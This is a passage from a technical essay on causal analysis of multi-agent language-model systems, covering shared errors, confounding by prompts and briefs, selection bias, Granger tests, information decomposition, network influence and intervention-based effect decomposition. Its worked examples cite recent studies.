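Difficulty explains most of the joint failures. Copies of Sonnet and copies of Opus fail together more often than difficulty explains, but this excess disappears when each observer is a different Claude model. More reasoning did not make the copies more independent. Raising Opus 5.5 to maximum effort multiplied its tokens per answer by 13, but on players who had received a hint, three copies were still equivalent to only 1.10 independent observers, compared with 1.11 before.

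"Difficulty" in such a calculation covers anything that makes a question hard for all the models in the study. If every model learned the same misconception from the same web pages, that misconception would count as difficulty. The split between difficulty and shared training therefore depends partly on which models the researchers include. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small set of science questions on which models from different companies made the same confident errors. It lists shared training biases, shared misconceptions and flawed questions as possible reasons, but does not determine which of them apply.

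Even if different models have less correlated errors, they may not fail together much less often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models judging the same claims. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example with easy and hard questions, each agent has an error rate of 0.4 and the correlation between their errors is 0.375, so both are wrong on 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 of the questions, or 250 of the 1,000. Reducing the correlation shrinks only the 0.09, because the 0.16 is the rate expected if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but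 the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For an engineer who wants fewer joint failures, a more accurate second agent may be a better choice than an unrelated one.

### Shared instructions, documents and briefings

Instructions can push agents towards the same answer when the agents have no other evidence. About a quarter of the players in Beaumaster and Schrater's games had received no hint, so the record held no evidence about their convention. Most copies answered "A", the option the prompt listed first. When the researchers swapped the two labels' definitions, most of these answers remained "A", even though its meaning had changed. Because this experiment changed the prompt itself, it is good evidence that the prompt caused the shared default.

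Instructions can make two agents agree on every run, but they can make the agents' answers to a given question rise and fall together only if the instructions vary between runs. Fortuna and Bertalanič found such a correlation by accident, because some of their runs used a different version of the prompt and all the members of a team received the same version. When they did not account for the prompt version, the remainders of teammates running on one model correlated at up to 0.65 on the same question. Someone looking for a hidden channel between those agents could easily have mistaken this correlation for evidence of one.

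A model's habits can also look like shared knowledge. In Ali's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies, so it appeared to know the answers to questions whose correct option was A. Moving the options to new letters exposes this, because a model that favors "A" will still tend to choose it after the correct answer has moved to another letter.

Shared documents are an obvious possible cause of agreement when agents search the web. If the council hired two researcher agents and both found the same out-of-date page, both would report the same low battery price without reading each other's notes. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three GPT-5.5 agents the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. The agents read the same documents and judged whether the documents supported a claim. Their errors were strongly correlated, and 49 of 120 test claims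 stayed wrong under every version of the role instructions that Ji tried. This fits the idea that discussion cannot supply evidence that none of the agents has. It is weak evidence about documents in particular, though, because the agents also shared a model, faced equally difficult claims, and saw one another's arguments before giving their final verdicts. Separating these causes would require giving some of the agents different documents.

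A retrieved document can also match an agent's action without causing it. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes a single agent that does household tasks and looks up records of its past work. A task that involves heating food brings up records that mention a microwave and also makes "go to microwave" the right action. The task is a common cause of the retrieved text and the action, so the agent might have gone to the microwave without any records. The same could be true if the text were a message from another agent.

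When an orchestrator briefs two agents, its message combines several of these causes. Suppose the brief is correct in 80% of runs, and each agent is right 90% of the time after a correct brief and 20% after an incorrect one. Agent B is then right in 86% of the runs in which A is right, but in only 43% of the runs in which A is wrong, although neither has read the other's work. The gap disappears when the comparison is limited to runs with a correct brief, or to runs with an incorrect one.

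Beaumaster and Schrater tested an extreme version, in which all three observers acted on a single model's reading of each player. Their errors were therefore identical, and three observers were no more useful than one. In games where the team had five lives, sharing a reading lost between 0.20 and 0.36 of the benefit that perfect readings would have brought, compared with equally accurate observers whose errors were independent. Separate copies of one model lost 0.15 to 0.19. Agents that can question what they are told would presumably do better than observers who have to accept it.

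Briefs are easier to control for than task difficulty because the trace records them, so an engineer can compare runs whose briefs contain the same mistake. But if the orchestrator reads agent A's answer before it briefs agent B, the brief is an intermediate step between the two answers rather than a confounder, and comparing only runs with the same brief would hide the effect A has on B through it.

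### What happens if we keep only some of the runs?

Agents' errors can look related even when the agents have no common cause, if someone selects the runs according to what the agents did. Suppose the researcher and the analyst each make a serious mistake in 20% of runs, independently of each other, and either mistake makes the run fail. Of 1,000 runs, 360 fail. An engineer who collects only the failures gets a distorted picture:

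| | All 1,000 runs | The 360 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst errs when the researcher erred | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Analyst errs when the researcher did not | 160 of 800 (20%) | 160 of 160 (100%) |

In the failed runs, the analyst seems far less likely to make a mistake when the researcher has made one. Looking only at failed runs creates this pattern, because if the researcher made no mistake, the analyst must have made one. The analyst's error rate in those runs is therefore 100%. Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes "collide" in the outcome used to select cases. If runs could also fail for other reasons, the rate would be below 100%, but the bias would be in the same direction.

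The bias can even reverse a real association. In the example with easy and hard questions, B is wrong on 62.5% of the questions that A gets wrong and 25% of those that A gets right. If we keep only the questions on which at least one agent was wrong, B is wrong on 100% of those that A gets right, so the two agents seem to fail on different questions.

Datasets built to study failures can have this problem. Who&When labels only one agent as responsible for each failed run, so blaming one agent always rules out blaming another, no matter how often they err together.

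Examining only runs that reached a late stage can make independent agents appear to influence each other. Suppose two analyst agents independently recommend "buy" or "wait", and the workflow calls a writer agent only if they agree, sending all other cases to a person. The analysts will then agree in every run that reaches the writer. An engineer who reads only the writer's logs might conclude that one analyst copies the other.

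Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured a selection effect with single models rather than teams. They tested whether a model's final answer to an arithmetic problem changed as it should after an edit to its reasoning. Some evaluations of this kind count only the problems that the model originally answered correctly. For GLM-5.3, on 1,000 problems, doing so raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. The general formula is:

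gap = Cov(X, K) / P(K = 1)

X is 1 if the run has the property under study and 0 otherwise, and K is 1 if the evaluator keeps the run and 0 otherwise. The average of X among kept runs minus its average among all runs equals the covariance of X and K divided by the fraction of runs kept. This is an algebraic identity, so it also applies to two agents, although the 7.4 points do not. If we keep only the questions that A answers correctly in the example with easy and hard questions, the covariance between A's and B's correctness is 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. Dividing by 0.6, the fraction of questions kept, gives 0.15, which is the rise in B's success rate from 0.60 to 0.75.

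Pan and Pan describe two ways such a gap can arise. Keeping only correct answers favours easy problems, on which the model may also respond better to edits. It can also create collider bias, since a model can reach a correct answer either through its written reasoning or through a shortcut. Differences in the number of operations per problem, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3. The rest is unexplained, and their detector found no use of shortcuts in the main experiments. They recommend evaluating every run whenever the property can be measured for all of them. For a multi-agent system, that means storing successful runs and runs that stopped early along with the failures.

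## What can be learned from records without intervening?

An engineer with a thousand stored traces may want to know which agents affect one another before running any experiments. Several statistical methods can measure associations in these traces, but an association equals a causal effect only under certain assumptions about how the traces were produced.

### Adjusting for common causes

Suppose the terrain is the only common cause of the notes and the recommendation in the bus workflow. An engineer can then work out the effect of the notes from the traces alone, by looking at flat and hilly towns separately and weighting the results by how common each kind of town is. If Z is the common cause:

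P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values of Z

For favourable notes, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60, which matches the result of pasting favourable notes into every run. The formula requires Z to include every common cause and exclude anything the notes affect. Both kinds of notes must also occur in both kinds of town. If the researcher agent always wrote favourable notes for flat towns, the traces would contain no information about what unfavourable notes do there.

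Agent traces have an advantage over most observational data because a complete record of the analyst's context and model includes everything that could have shaped its recommendation, apart from chance. But the text of the question differs for every council, so hardly any two runs differ only in the notes.

Running the workflow many times on one question avoids this problem. The question, instructions and model stay the same, and the notes vary only because of the researcher's random sampling and search results. Comparing the recommendations that follow favourable and unfavourable notes is close to a randomised experiment. The comparison could still mislead if the analyst also searches the web, because both agents might find the same news story. It also measures the effect of the notes as a whole, so if favourable notes tend to be longer and more confident, it can't isolate the effect of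 the battery price.

### Prediction over time

When agents exchange many messages, an engineer can check whether one agent's past outputs help to predict another's next output. The Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, does this with a regression:

Yₜ = a + b × Yₜ₋₁ + c × Xₜ₋₁ + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if c differs from zero, meaning that X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. The regression can include longer histories and other recorded variables. Transfer entropy measures the same kind of improvement without assuming a straight-line relationship:

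TE(X → Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and X)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Applying either method to agents requires turning their messages into numbers or categories, such as "buy" and "wait".

Two simple cases show that transfer entropy, which measures prediction, is not a reliable test of causation. In one, an orchestrator tosses a coin every round and tells the researcher the result immediately and the analyst one round later. Both agents write down what they hear. The researcher's last message predicts the analyst's next one perfectly, so the transfer entropy from researcher to analyst is 1 bit, although the analyst never reads the researcher's messages. In the other, the researcher alternates between "buy" and "wait", and the analyst copies the researcher's previous answer. The analyst's own past already predicts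 its next answer, so the transfer entropy is zero, even though changing the researcher's answer would change the analyst's.

Records can show that X causes Y only if no unrecorded factor affects X first and Y later, and if the analysis looks back far enough to include X. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) simulated a door that opened three steps after an agent operated a switch. Their method found none of the true mechanism when it looked back fewer than three steps, and about 60% of it when it looked back at least three. An analysis that looks back too few turns could similarly miss the effect of a message that one agent saves to a file and another opens 20 turns later.

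### Information that several agents carry together

Some methods analyze how a group's information is divided among its members. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) distinguishes three types of information that two sources can carry about a target. Information is redundant if each source provides it on its own, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. For example, suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the target is whether the coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it, so the whole bit of information is synergistic.

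For sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the decomposition is:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The three equations have four unknowns, so researchers must add a definition of redundancy. One common choice is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Riedl and Rosas note that some properties people want from a definition are incompatible, and that results also depend on the chosen parts, target and timescale.

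Synergy does not imply that the agents influenced each other. For example, the two agents with coins need not have communicated. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) likewise claims no causal direction for its measures beyond the order of events in time.

Riedl's experiments used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total can swing back and forth around the target, so it helps if some agents adjust differently from others.

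There were 200 groups in each of three conditions. One gave the agents only the game's instructions, another added a different persona for each agent, and the last added personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Riedl measured whether two agents' current guesses jointly predicted their next guesses in a way that neither did alone. He also measured whether the group's error predicted its own next value better than the individual guesses did:

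score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, relative to an equal share of the target.

Estimates of information from short records tend to be too high, so Riedl compared them with estimates from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles but keeps the round's total. The other rearranged short blocks of rounds, which destroys the order of events. According to the paper's appendix, the blocks moved together for all ten agents. An estimate higher than those from the second shuffle therefore shows that the order of rounds matters, possibly because each agent responds to its own earlier guesses and to the shared feedback.

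About 32% of groups had significant synergy between pairs at the 5% level. On the group-error score, only 3.5% of groups did, fewer than chance alone would be expected to produce, although a test that pooled all 600 groups was highly significant. The choice of comparison also mattered. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the p-values for synergy between pairs were:

| What was removed before comparing with shuffled data | Game only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
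|---|---|---|---|
| A steady trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of simulated agents using simple binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl regards the second row as the stricter test and concludes that only the last condition shows coordination beyond what shared trends and following the feedback would produce. But the result for every condition reversed when the baseline changed, so the evidence for synergy in any one condition is fragile.

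Riedl's random assignment of prompts supports a firmer conclusion, because differences between conditions larger than chance would produce are effects of the prompts. Personas made agents' guesses differ more consistently, and the instruction to think about others made them differ more consistently still. The guesses of three agents clearly predicted the group's next error only with that instruction. The overall success rate did not differ significantly between conditions.

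None of this establishes that the prompts made agents influence one another more. A prompt can change the pattern across the group by changing how each agent plays, without making any agent more sensitive to the others. The experiment also did not randomise synergy. Riedl estimated that the instruction to think about others raised success through synergy, but the result was borderline (p = 0.053), and the estimate is valid only if nothing unmeasured affected both synergy and success.

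### Influence in a network of agents

Chirper.ai is a social network where every account is a language model agent. People write a short description of each agent, and the agent then posts and follows other accounts on its own. In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) analysed a year of records from about 20,000 English-language agents. They used GPT-4o-mini to score each agent's weekly posts from 0 (stereotypically masculine language) to 100 (stereotypically feminine language).

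Agents tended to follow others with similar scores, partly because they were more likely to start following similar agents. In the first eight weeks, a one-standard-deviation difference in score reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. To test whether agents also became more like the accounts they followed, the researchers used a regression that resembles a Granger test. It predicted the weekly change in an agent's score from its own previous score and the average previous score of the accounts it followed, controlling for lasting differences between agents and for events that affected all agents in a given week.

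Such regressions face what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, and knows nothing about mirrors, can't tell which one moves the other. Similarly, a group's average behaviour may affect its members, but it also consists of their behaviour. Suppose an agent's score y depends on the group's average score ȳ, its own profile x and the group's average profile x̄:

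y = aȳ + bx̄ + cx + chance

Averaging over a large group gives ȳ = (b + c)x̄ / (1 − a), so the average score is a multiple of the average profile. If c = 1, then a = 0.5 with b = 0 produces the same records as a = 0 with b = 1, even though agents imitate one another's language in the first case and respond only to one another's profiles in the second. Using last week's scores, as the Chirper study did, helps only partly, because agents may have been reading each other, or responding to the same events, for many weeks.

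Networks offer a possible way out, because agents follow different accounts. Fadaei and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument was the average score of accounts two steps away, meaning accounts that an agent's followees followed but the agent did not. If those accounts can reach the agent only through its followees, any association between their language and the agent's later change must have passed through the followees. In the simplest case, the estimate is:

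effect = (association of instrument with outcome) / (association of instrument with suspected cause)

The estimated influence was statistically significant in only two of the seven periods. In weeks 33–40 it was 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the followees' average, and in weeks 41–48 it was 0.25. The ordinary regression gave 0.02 and 0.05 for the same periods.

The instrument clearly predicted the followees' scores in most periods, although it was weak in weeks 9–16. It is much less clear that the instrument was connected with the agent's language only through those scores. The platform offered agents actions drawn from recent activity, such as liking posts or following new accounts, so an agent could have directly read posts by accounts two steps away. The accounts were also connected partly because they were similar, and a new topic could have changed the language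 of a whole cluster at once. An update to one of the platform's several models could have done the same if the agents using that model followed one another. Adjusting for events that affected everyone would not remove either of these cluster-wide effects.

A small leak of this kind can matter because the formula magnifies it. Suppose that a rise of 1 in the instrument goes with a rise of 0.2 in the followees' average. A direct association of 0.05 between the instrument and the agent's change would then produce an estimate of 0.25 (0.05 / 0.2), even if followees had no influence. The larger estimates might instead be right, since noisy gender scores would push the ordinary regression's estimate towards zero. A useful check would be to test whether accounts two steps away predict an agent's changes before the follow that connects them exists. For now, the study is weak evidence that the agents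 influenced one another.

### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the arrows of a causal graph from data. Many look for associations that disappear when other variables are held constant. If the notes and the report are associated overall, but not among runs with the same recommendation, the algorithm removes the direct arrow between them. This pattern would arise whether the notes affected the report through the recommendation or the recommendation caused both. For agents, the order of events usually shows which way the arrows point, so hidden common causes are the bigger problem.

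These algorithms also assume faithfulness, which means that effects do not cancel in a way that makes variables connected by arrows look unrelated. In Zhang and Emu's experiment with pairs of agents, the presence of a message and its content had opposite effects that nearly cancelled. An algorithm given only whether a message arrived and whether the answer was right could easily have missed the connection between them.

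Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPlan*, learned a graph from records of a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The arrows run from a player's previous action and the current state of the game to the player's next action. The program then uses the strength of the arrows to adjust a language model's choice of action. The paper argues that the data identify the true graph under six conditions:

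- Chance adds to each outcome in a way that does not depend on the inputs.
- There are no hidden confounders.
- The associations in the data match those implied by the graph.
- The functions linking causes to effects belong to a suitable class.
- The graph has no cycles.
- There is enough data.

The additive noise condition conflicts with the paper's data, where an action either happens (1) or does not (0). If the inputs make an action 90% likely, the noise must be 0.1 or −0.9 to bring the total to 1 or 0. If they make it 30% likely, the noise must be 0.7 or −0.3. The noise therefore depends on the inputs unless the action is fully predictable. The same problem arises whenever a language agent chooses from a list of options.

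The method also leaves out the partner's previous action. This is harmless if the current state of the game captures everything relevant about that action, but an agent that remembers its partner's moves would violate the condition that there are no hidden confounders. The program prevents cycles by deleting the weaker of any two opposite arrows, even though both effects can be real. For example, picking up an onion can lead to putting it in the pot, which can lead to picking up another. Unrolling the graph over time would keep both arrows without creating a cycle.

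CausalPlan improved play, for example by about 22% on average with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which suggests the learned graph is useful as advice. But the data came from another trained player, so the graph's arrows may describe that player's habits rather than the causes of a language model's choices.

Ghosh and colleagues allow for a hidden confounder. Their agents are not language models, but they share a problem with many agent teams: an unrecorded intent or plan can drive several agents' actions at once. If two agents always push a door together, the records can't show whose push opens it. The proposed solution is to record everyone's actions and adjust for them:

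P(next state | do(aᵢ), history) = Σ P(next state | aᵢ, others' actions, history) × P(others' actions | history)

This works only if the hidden intent affects the next state only through the recorded actions. That is plausible when the state is that of a door, but less plausible when it includes another agent's next message, because a plan that lasts several turns could shape that message directly.

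The agents must also sometimes act differently in the same situation. Ghosh and colleagues ensured this by replacing some of the agents' actions with random ones, so their best results do not come from passive records. This approach is harder to use in teams, because if three agents each independently act randomly 10% of the time, all three do so together in only one step in 1,000.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs made better predictions in unfamiliar situations. But the link disappeared among models whose training data had the same amount of randomness, because the randomness was a common cause of better graphs and better predictions. An accurate graph helped mainly when agents could see only part of their surroundings or when the layout changed.

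### A causal method for tracing failures

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies causal discovery to logs of failed runs. The method starts from a graph of how data moved between agents and reverses every arrow, a step called "performance causal inversion". In the paper's own example, however, causation runs in the same direction as the data, because a data collector causes an analyst to fail by giving it incomplete data. Following the arrows backwards is a sensible way to search for a cause, but it doesn't reverse the direction of causation.

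To find the responsible step, the method computes features of each step and tests which ones remain associated after allowing for a summary of the task, the settings and the course of the run. The paper includes a proof that the method recovers the true graph with enough data if, among other conditions, this summary captures all the confounding. The paper also lists fluctuations in outside services as a hidden confounder, and a summary of the log may not capture fluctuations that the log doesn't record. One of the paper's two datasets, Who&When, contains only failed runs. Without successful runs for comparison, the method can't determine from this dataset which steps make failure more likely unless it adds assumptions about what success would have looked like.

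The method also simulates whether the task would have succeeded if a given agent or step had performed normally, so the result is only as reliable as the model behind the simulation. It identified the right step in 36.2% of the automatically designed systems' runs and 18.2% of the hand-built system's runs, better than the three language-model methods it was compared with. Removing the inversion of the arrows lowered the first figure to 28.1%. This suggests that the inversion helps to match human labels, but it does not show that the inverted arrows are causal.

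The paper's strongest evidence comes from an intervention. For 50 failed runs, GPT-4o used the method's diagnosis to rewrite the suspected step, and the researchers reran the system from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. The diagnoses were therefore useful for making repairs, but this may be because they identified the right step or because they described what to fix. Separating the two explanations would require equally careful repairs at other steps.

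### Suggesting links and ruling them out

Logs are useful for choosing which links to test first. An engineer might start with messages that predict a later answer even after adjusting for the question, or with an agent whose notes vary a lot between runs of the same question. A weak association is a poor reason to drop a link, as the example of the analyst who copies an alternating researcher shows.

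Complete logs can also rule links out. Starting from the researcher's notes, an engineer can mark every context that contains them, then every output produced from those contexts, then every context that contains one of those outputs, and so on. An output that remains unmarked did not depend on the notes through any recorded text. This requires a record of everything each agent read, including tool results and stored files. It also requires a record of what the software did, because notes that never reached the writer could still have affected its report if, for example, their length caused the software to cut another message from the writer's context.

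Sometimes the log is enough to rule out an effect even where a path exists. In Riedl's game, one agent's guess can affect the others only by changing the feedback. Suppose the target is 200, the total is 260 and one agent guessed 25. Any other guess from 0 to 50 would have put the total between 235 and 285, so the feedback would still have been "too high", and the guess made no difference to what the other agents did next. We can't do the same calculation for a language model's response to a different message, because that response, unlike the feedback, doesn't follow a known rule.

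## What can be changed in a running system, and what does each change measure?

Suppose an engineer suspects from the logs that the researcher's notes influence the final report. To test this, the engineer could rewrite the notes, withhold them from the writer, or run the researcher on a different model. These experiments can give different answers for the same workflow because each compares a different pair of situations.

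### Six kinds of change

| Change | Comparison | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a message | Substitute text vs original text | Does the content of this message matter? |
| Delete a message | No message vs original message | Does the receiver do better with this message than without it? |
| Cut a link | Link blocked for the whole run vs link open | Does one agent need to hear from the other? |
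| Correct or corrupt an agent's output | Right or wrong output vs usual output | Would the result change if this agent were right, or wrong? |
| Replace an agent's model | New model vs usual model | Would another model do better in this position? |
| Edit shared memory or a tool result | Edited information vs original information | How much does the result depend on this information? |

In each case, the engineer leaves the rest of the system alone and lets everything after the change run as usual.

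An engineer must replace a message after the sender finishes writing it and before the receiver starts reading it. Zhang and Emu intervene at this point in their tests and require that no other route between the agents changes. The substitute determines what the experiment measures. Substituting notes about a different town would test whether the analyst uses anything specific to the original town. A test of the conclusion alone should keep the rest of the message much the same. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a handoff in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent, which usually has its own evidence, gives the final one. They reversed the draft's conclusion but kept its citations and step-by-step format, so the two versions shared 60–73% of their tokens.

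Deleting a message tests something different from corrupting it, because a receiver without a message may work out the answer by itself. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which tests single models rather than teams, therefore separates three conditions, in which the prompt contains the right answer to a subtask, a wrong answer, or no answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the writer's report is right in 95% of runs with correct notes, 80% with no notes and 40% with wrong notes. Deleting correct notes then lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points and corrupting them lowers it by 55, so an engineer who tried only deletion might conclude that the notes have little effect.

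The effect of deleting a message also depends on whether the sender was right. Gong and colleagues found that removing messages from a sender that had been wrong raised the receiver's accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 points, depending on the benchmark, while removing messages from a sender that had been right lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. An average over all messages would therefore largely reflect how often the sender was right.

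Cutting a link blocks everything that one agent sends to another during the run. In the bus workflow, cutting the link from the researcher to the writer withholds the notes from the writer but not from the analyst. Correcting or corrupting the researcher's output changes the notes for both agents. The engineer must decide how wrong to make a corrupted output, because the analyst might accept a battery price that is 10% too low but reject an absurd one.

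Replacing an agent's model affects everything that agent writes, so researchers cannot tell which message made the difference. On questions that the sender had answered wrongly, Gong and colleagues first deleted the sender's message and then also replaced the receiver's model. On a benchmark of database queries, deleting the message added 10.9 points, and replacing the model added another 10.9. On questions that require combining several facts, the gains were 6.7 and 24.1 points. The gains might have split differently if the researchers had replaced the model first.

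Editing a tool result can help show whether an error came from the source or from how an agent read it. If correcting the price on the web page fixes the report, the page was part of the problem. If the page was already right, the error probably arose when the researcher copied it. An edit to a shared file affects every agent that opens the file later, including any the engineer has forgotten about. The engineer must also choose whether to rerun later tool calls or reuse their recorded results, because reusing them blocks any effect the edit would have had through those calls.

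Shah defines similar operations for a single agent taking many steps: forcing an action, replacing a tool result, editing the history, and swapping the model from a given step onwards. The same operations work with several agents, but an edit to the history must then specify which agent's context it changes. Shah's fifth operation redraws an action from the same model and changes nothing else, which measures how much the outcome depends on the agent's random choice at that step.

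### Total, direct and indirect effects

Most of these experiments measure a total effect, which is the change in an outcome when someone sets a variable and everything downstream can respond. For example, correcting the researcher's notes may improve the report directly, and may also improve it through a better recommendation from the analyst.

To separate these routes, take a single question from one town and run the workflow on it many times. Suppose the notes, the recommendation and the report are each simply right or wrong. The analyst is right in 90% of runs with right notes and 30% of runs with wrong notes. The writer's success depends on both inputs:

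| Notes | Recommendation | Report is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 95% |
| Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Wrong | Right | 60% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10% |

If an engineer sets the notes and lets the analyst and the writer respond:

P(report right | do(notes right)) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

P(report right | do(notes wrong)) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

total effect = 0.905 − 0.25 = 0.655

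The controlled direct effect is the change in an outcome when someone sets a variable while holding named intermediate variables fixed. Here, the engineer pastes the same recommendation into the writer's context under both conditions and changes only the notes:

controlled direct effect, recommendation right = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35

controlled direct effect, recommendation wrong = 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40

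The more useful number depends on the purpose. If the council plans to have an expert correct every recommendation before the writer sees it, 0.35 is the relevant number.

The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because holding the recommendation fixed would block the indirect route and leave the direct one open. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, solves this by letting different parts of the system respond to different values of the cause. The writer keeps the wrong notes, while the analyst responds as it would to the right ones:

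indirect effect = Σ P(report right | notes wrong, a) × [P(a | notes right) − P(a | notes wrong)], summed over recommendations a

= 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.7) = 0.30

Pearl's natural direct effect covers the opposite case, where the writer gets the right notes while the analyst responds as it would to the wrong ones. The effect is 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.385, an average of the two controlled direct effects weighted by how often the analyst is right when the notes are wrong.

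Such effects are hard to measure directly in human patients, because the researcher would need to know how each patient would have behaved under a treatment they did not receive. In a multi-agent system, an engineer can run the analyst on the right notes and paste its recommendation into the context of a writer that has the wrong notes. In the example, the report is then right in 55% of runs, compared with 25% when both agents have the wrong notes. This difference of 30 percentage points is the indirect effect, provided that the two agents' random inputs are independent. However, the recommendation may quote a battery price that contradicts the writer's notes. Such a contradiction would rarely occur in an ordinary run, and the writer might respond to it unusually.

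### Why the parts need not add up

The natural direct effect and the indirect effect sum to 0.685, which is 0.03 more than the total effect, because the notes and the recommendation partly substitute for each other. A right recommendation raises the writer's success by 50 points when the notes are wrong, but by only 45 when the notes are right. Both effects measure improvement over the case where everything follows from wrong notes, so adding them counts some of the benefit twice. They would sum exactly to the total effect if a right recommendation raised success by the same amount whether the notes were right or wrong.

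The mismatch can be much larger. Suppose the analyst is right exactly when the notes are right, and the writer needs only one right source. Correcting the notes then turns every wrong report into a right one, and the total, direct and indirect effects are all 1. If the writer instead needs both sources to be right, the total effect is still 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient either, because holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero stops the treatment from working.

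Pearl proves a relation that always holds:

total effect of a change = indirect effect of that change − natural direct effect of the reverse change

The reverse change switches the writer's notes from right to wrong while the analyst still responds to the right ones. This lowers the writer's success from 0.905 to 0.55, an effect of −0.355. Subtracting that effect from 0.30 gives 0.30 + 0.355 = 0.655.

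Another solution is to give the overlap its own terms. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a four-part formula due to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Using a wrong recommendation as the reference point, the example gives:

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, recommendation wrong | 0.400 |
| Interaction with the recommendations the analyst already gets right | −0.015 |
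| Interaction with the recommendations that the right notes fix | −0.030 |
| Indirect effect | 0.300 |
| Total effect | 0.655 |

A claim about the share of an effect that went through an agent therefore needs to state the formula used. The analyst's share here is 46% if we divide the indirect effect by the total effect, but 41% if we subtract the natural direct effect from the total and count the remainder as indirect.

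### Forcing one agent's output

Shen, Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured total effects in teams with different communication graphs. They manipulated one agent at a time and checked whether the team's final answer flipped between right and wrong. For agent i in graph G answering question Q:

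CAPEᵢ(G, Q) = 1 if do(Oᵢ = ôᵢ) flips the final answer, and 0 otherwise

Oᵢ is the agent's output and ôᵢ is the manipulated version. CAPE stands for Counterfactual Agent Propagation Effect. A second measure, the Total Counterfactual Topology Effect, combines the results for all N agents:

TCTE(G, Q) = (1/N) × Σ CAPEᵢ(G, Q) / √dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the number of links agent i has. The division reduces the weight of well-connected agents.

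Each team had six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles and answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The communication graphs ranged from fully connected to a chain in which each agent passes its output only to the next. For each graph, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the team had originally answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 that it had answered incorrectly.

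With forced errors, TCTE was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full graph. With supplied answers, it was 10.5% higher in the full graph than in the chain. Dense graphs thus spread both errors and good answers more readily, and the teams were most accurate at intermediate densities.

The weighting makes the size of these differences harder to interpret than plain flip rates would. If manipulating any agent always flipped the final answer, TCTE would be about 0.80 in a chain of six agents but only 0.45 in a full graph, where every agent has five links. The chain therefore gets a higher score for the same flip rate, yet it still scored lower. If the 19% is relative to the full graph's score, and flips are equally common for all agents within a graph, a forced error flipped the final answer less than half as often in the chain as in the full graph.

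The experiment also differs from the formula, which sets an agent's output. The researchers instead changed the agent's prompt, either to make it answer wrongly or to tell it the right answer. The agent might not comply, and the new prompt might change its tone or the length of its explanation as well as its answer. CAPE also counts flips that would have occurred if the agents had run again with unchanged prompts.

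### Removing one link at a time

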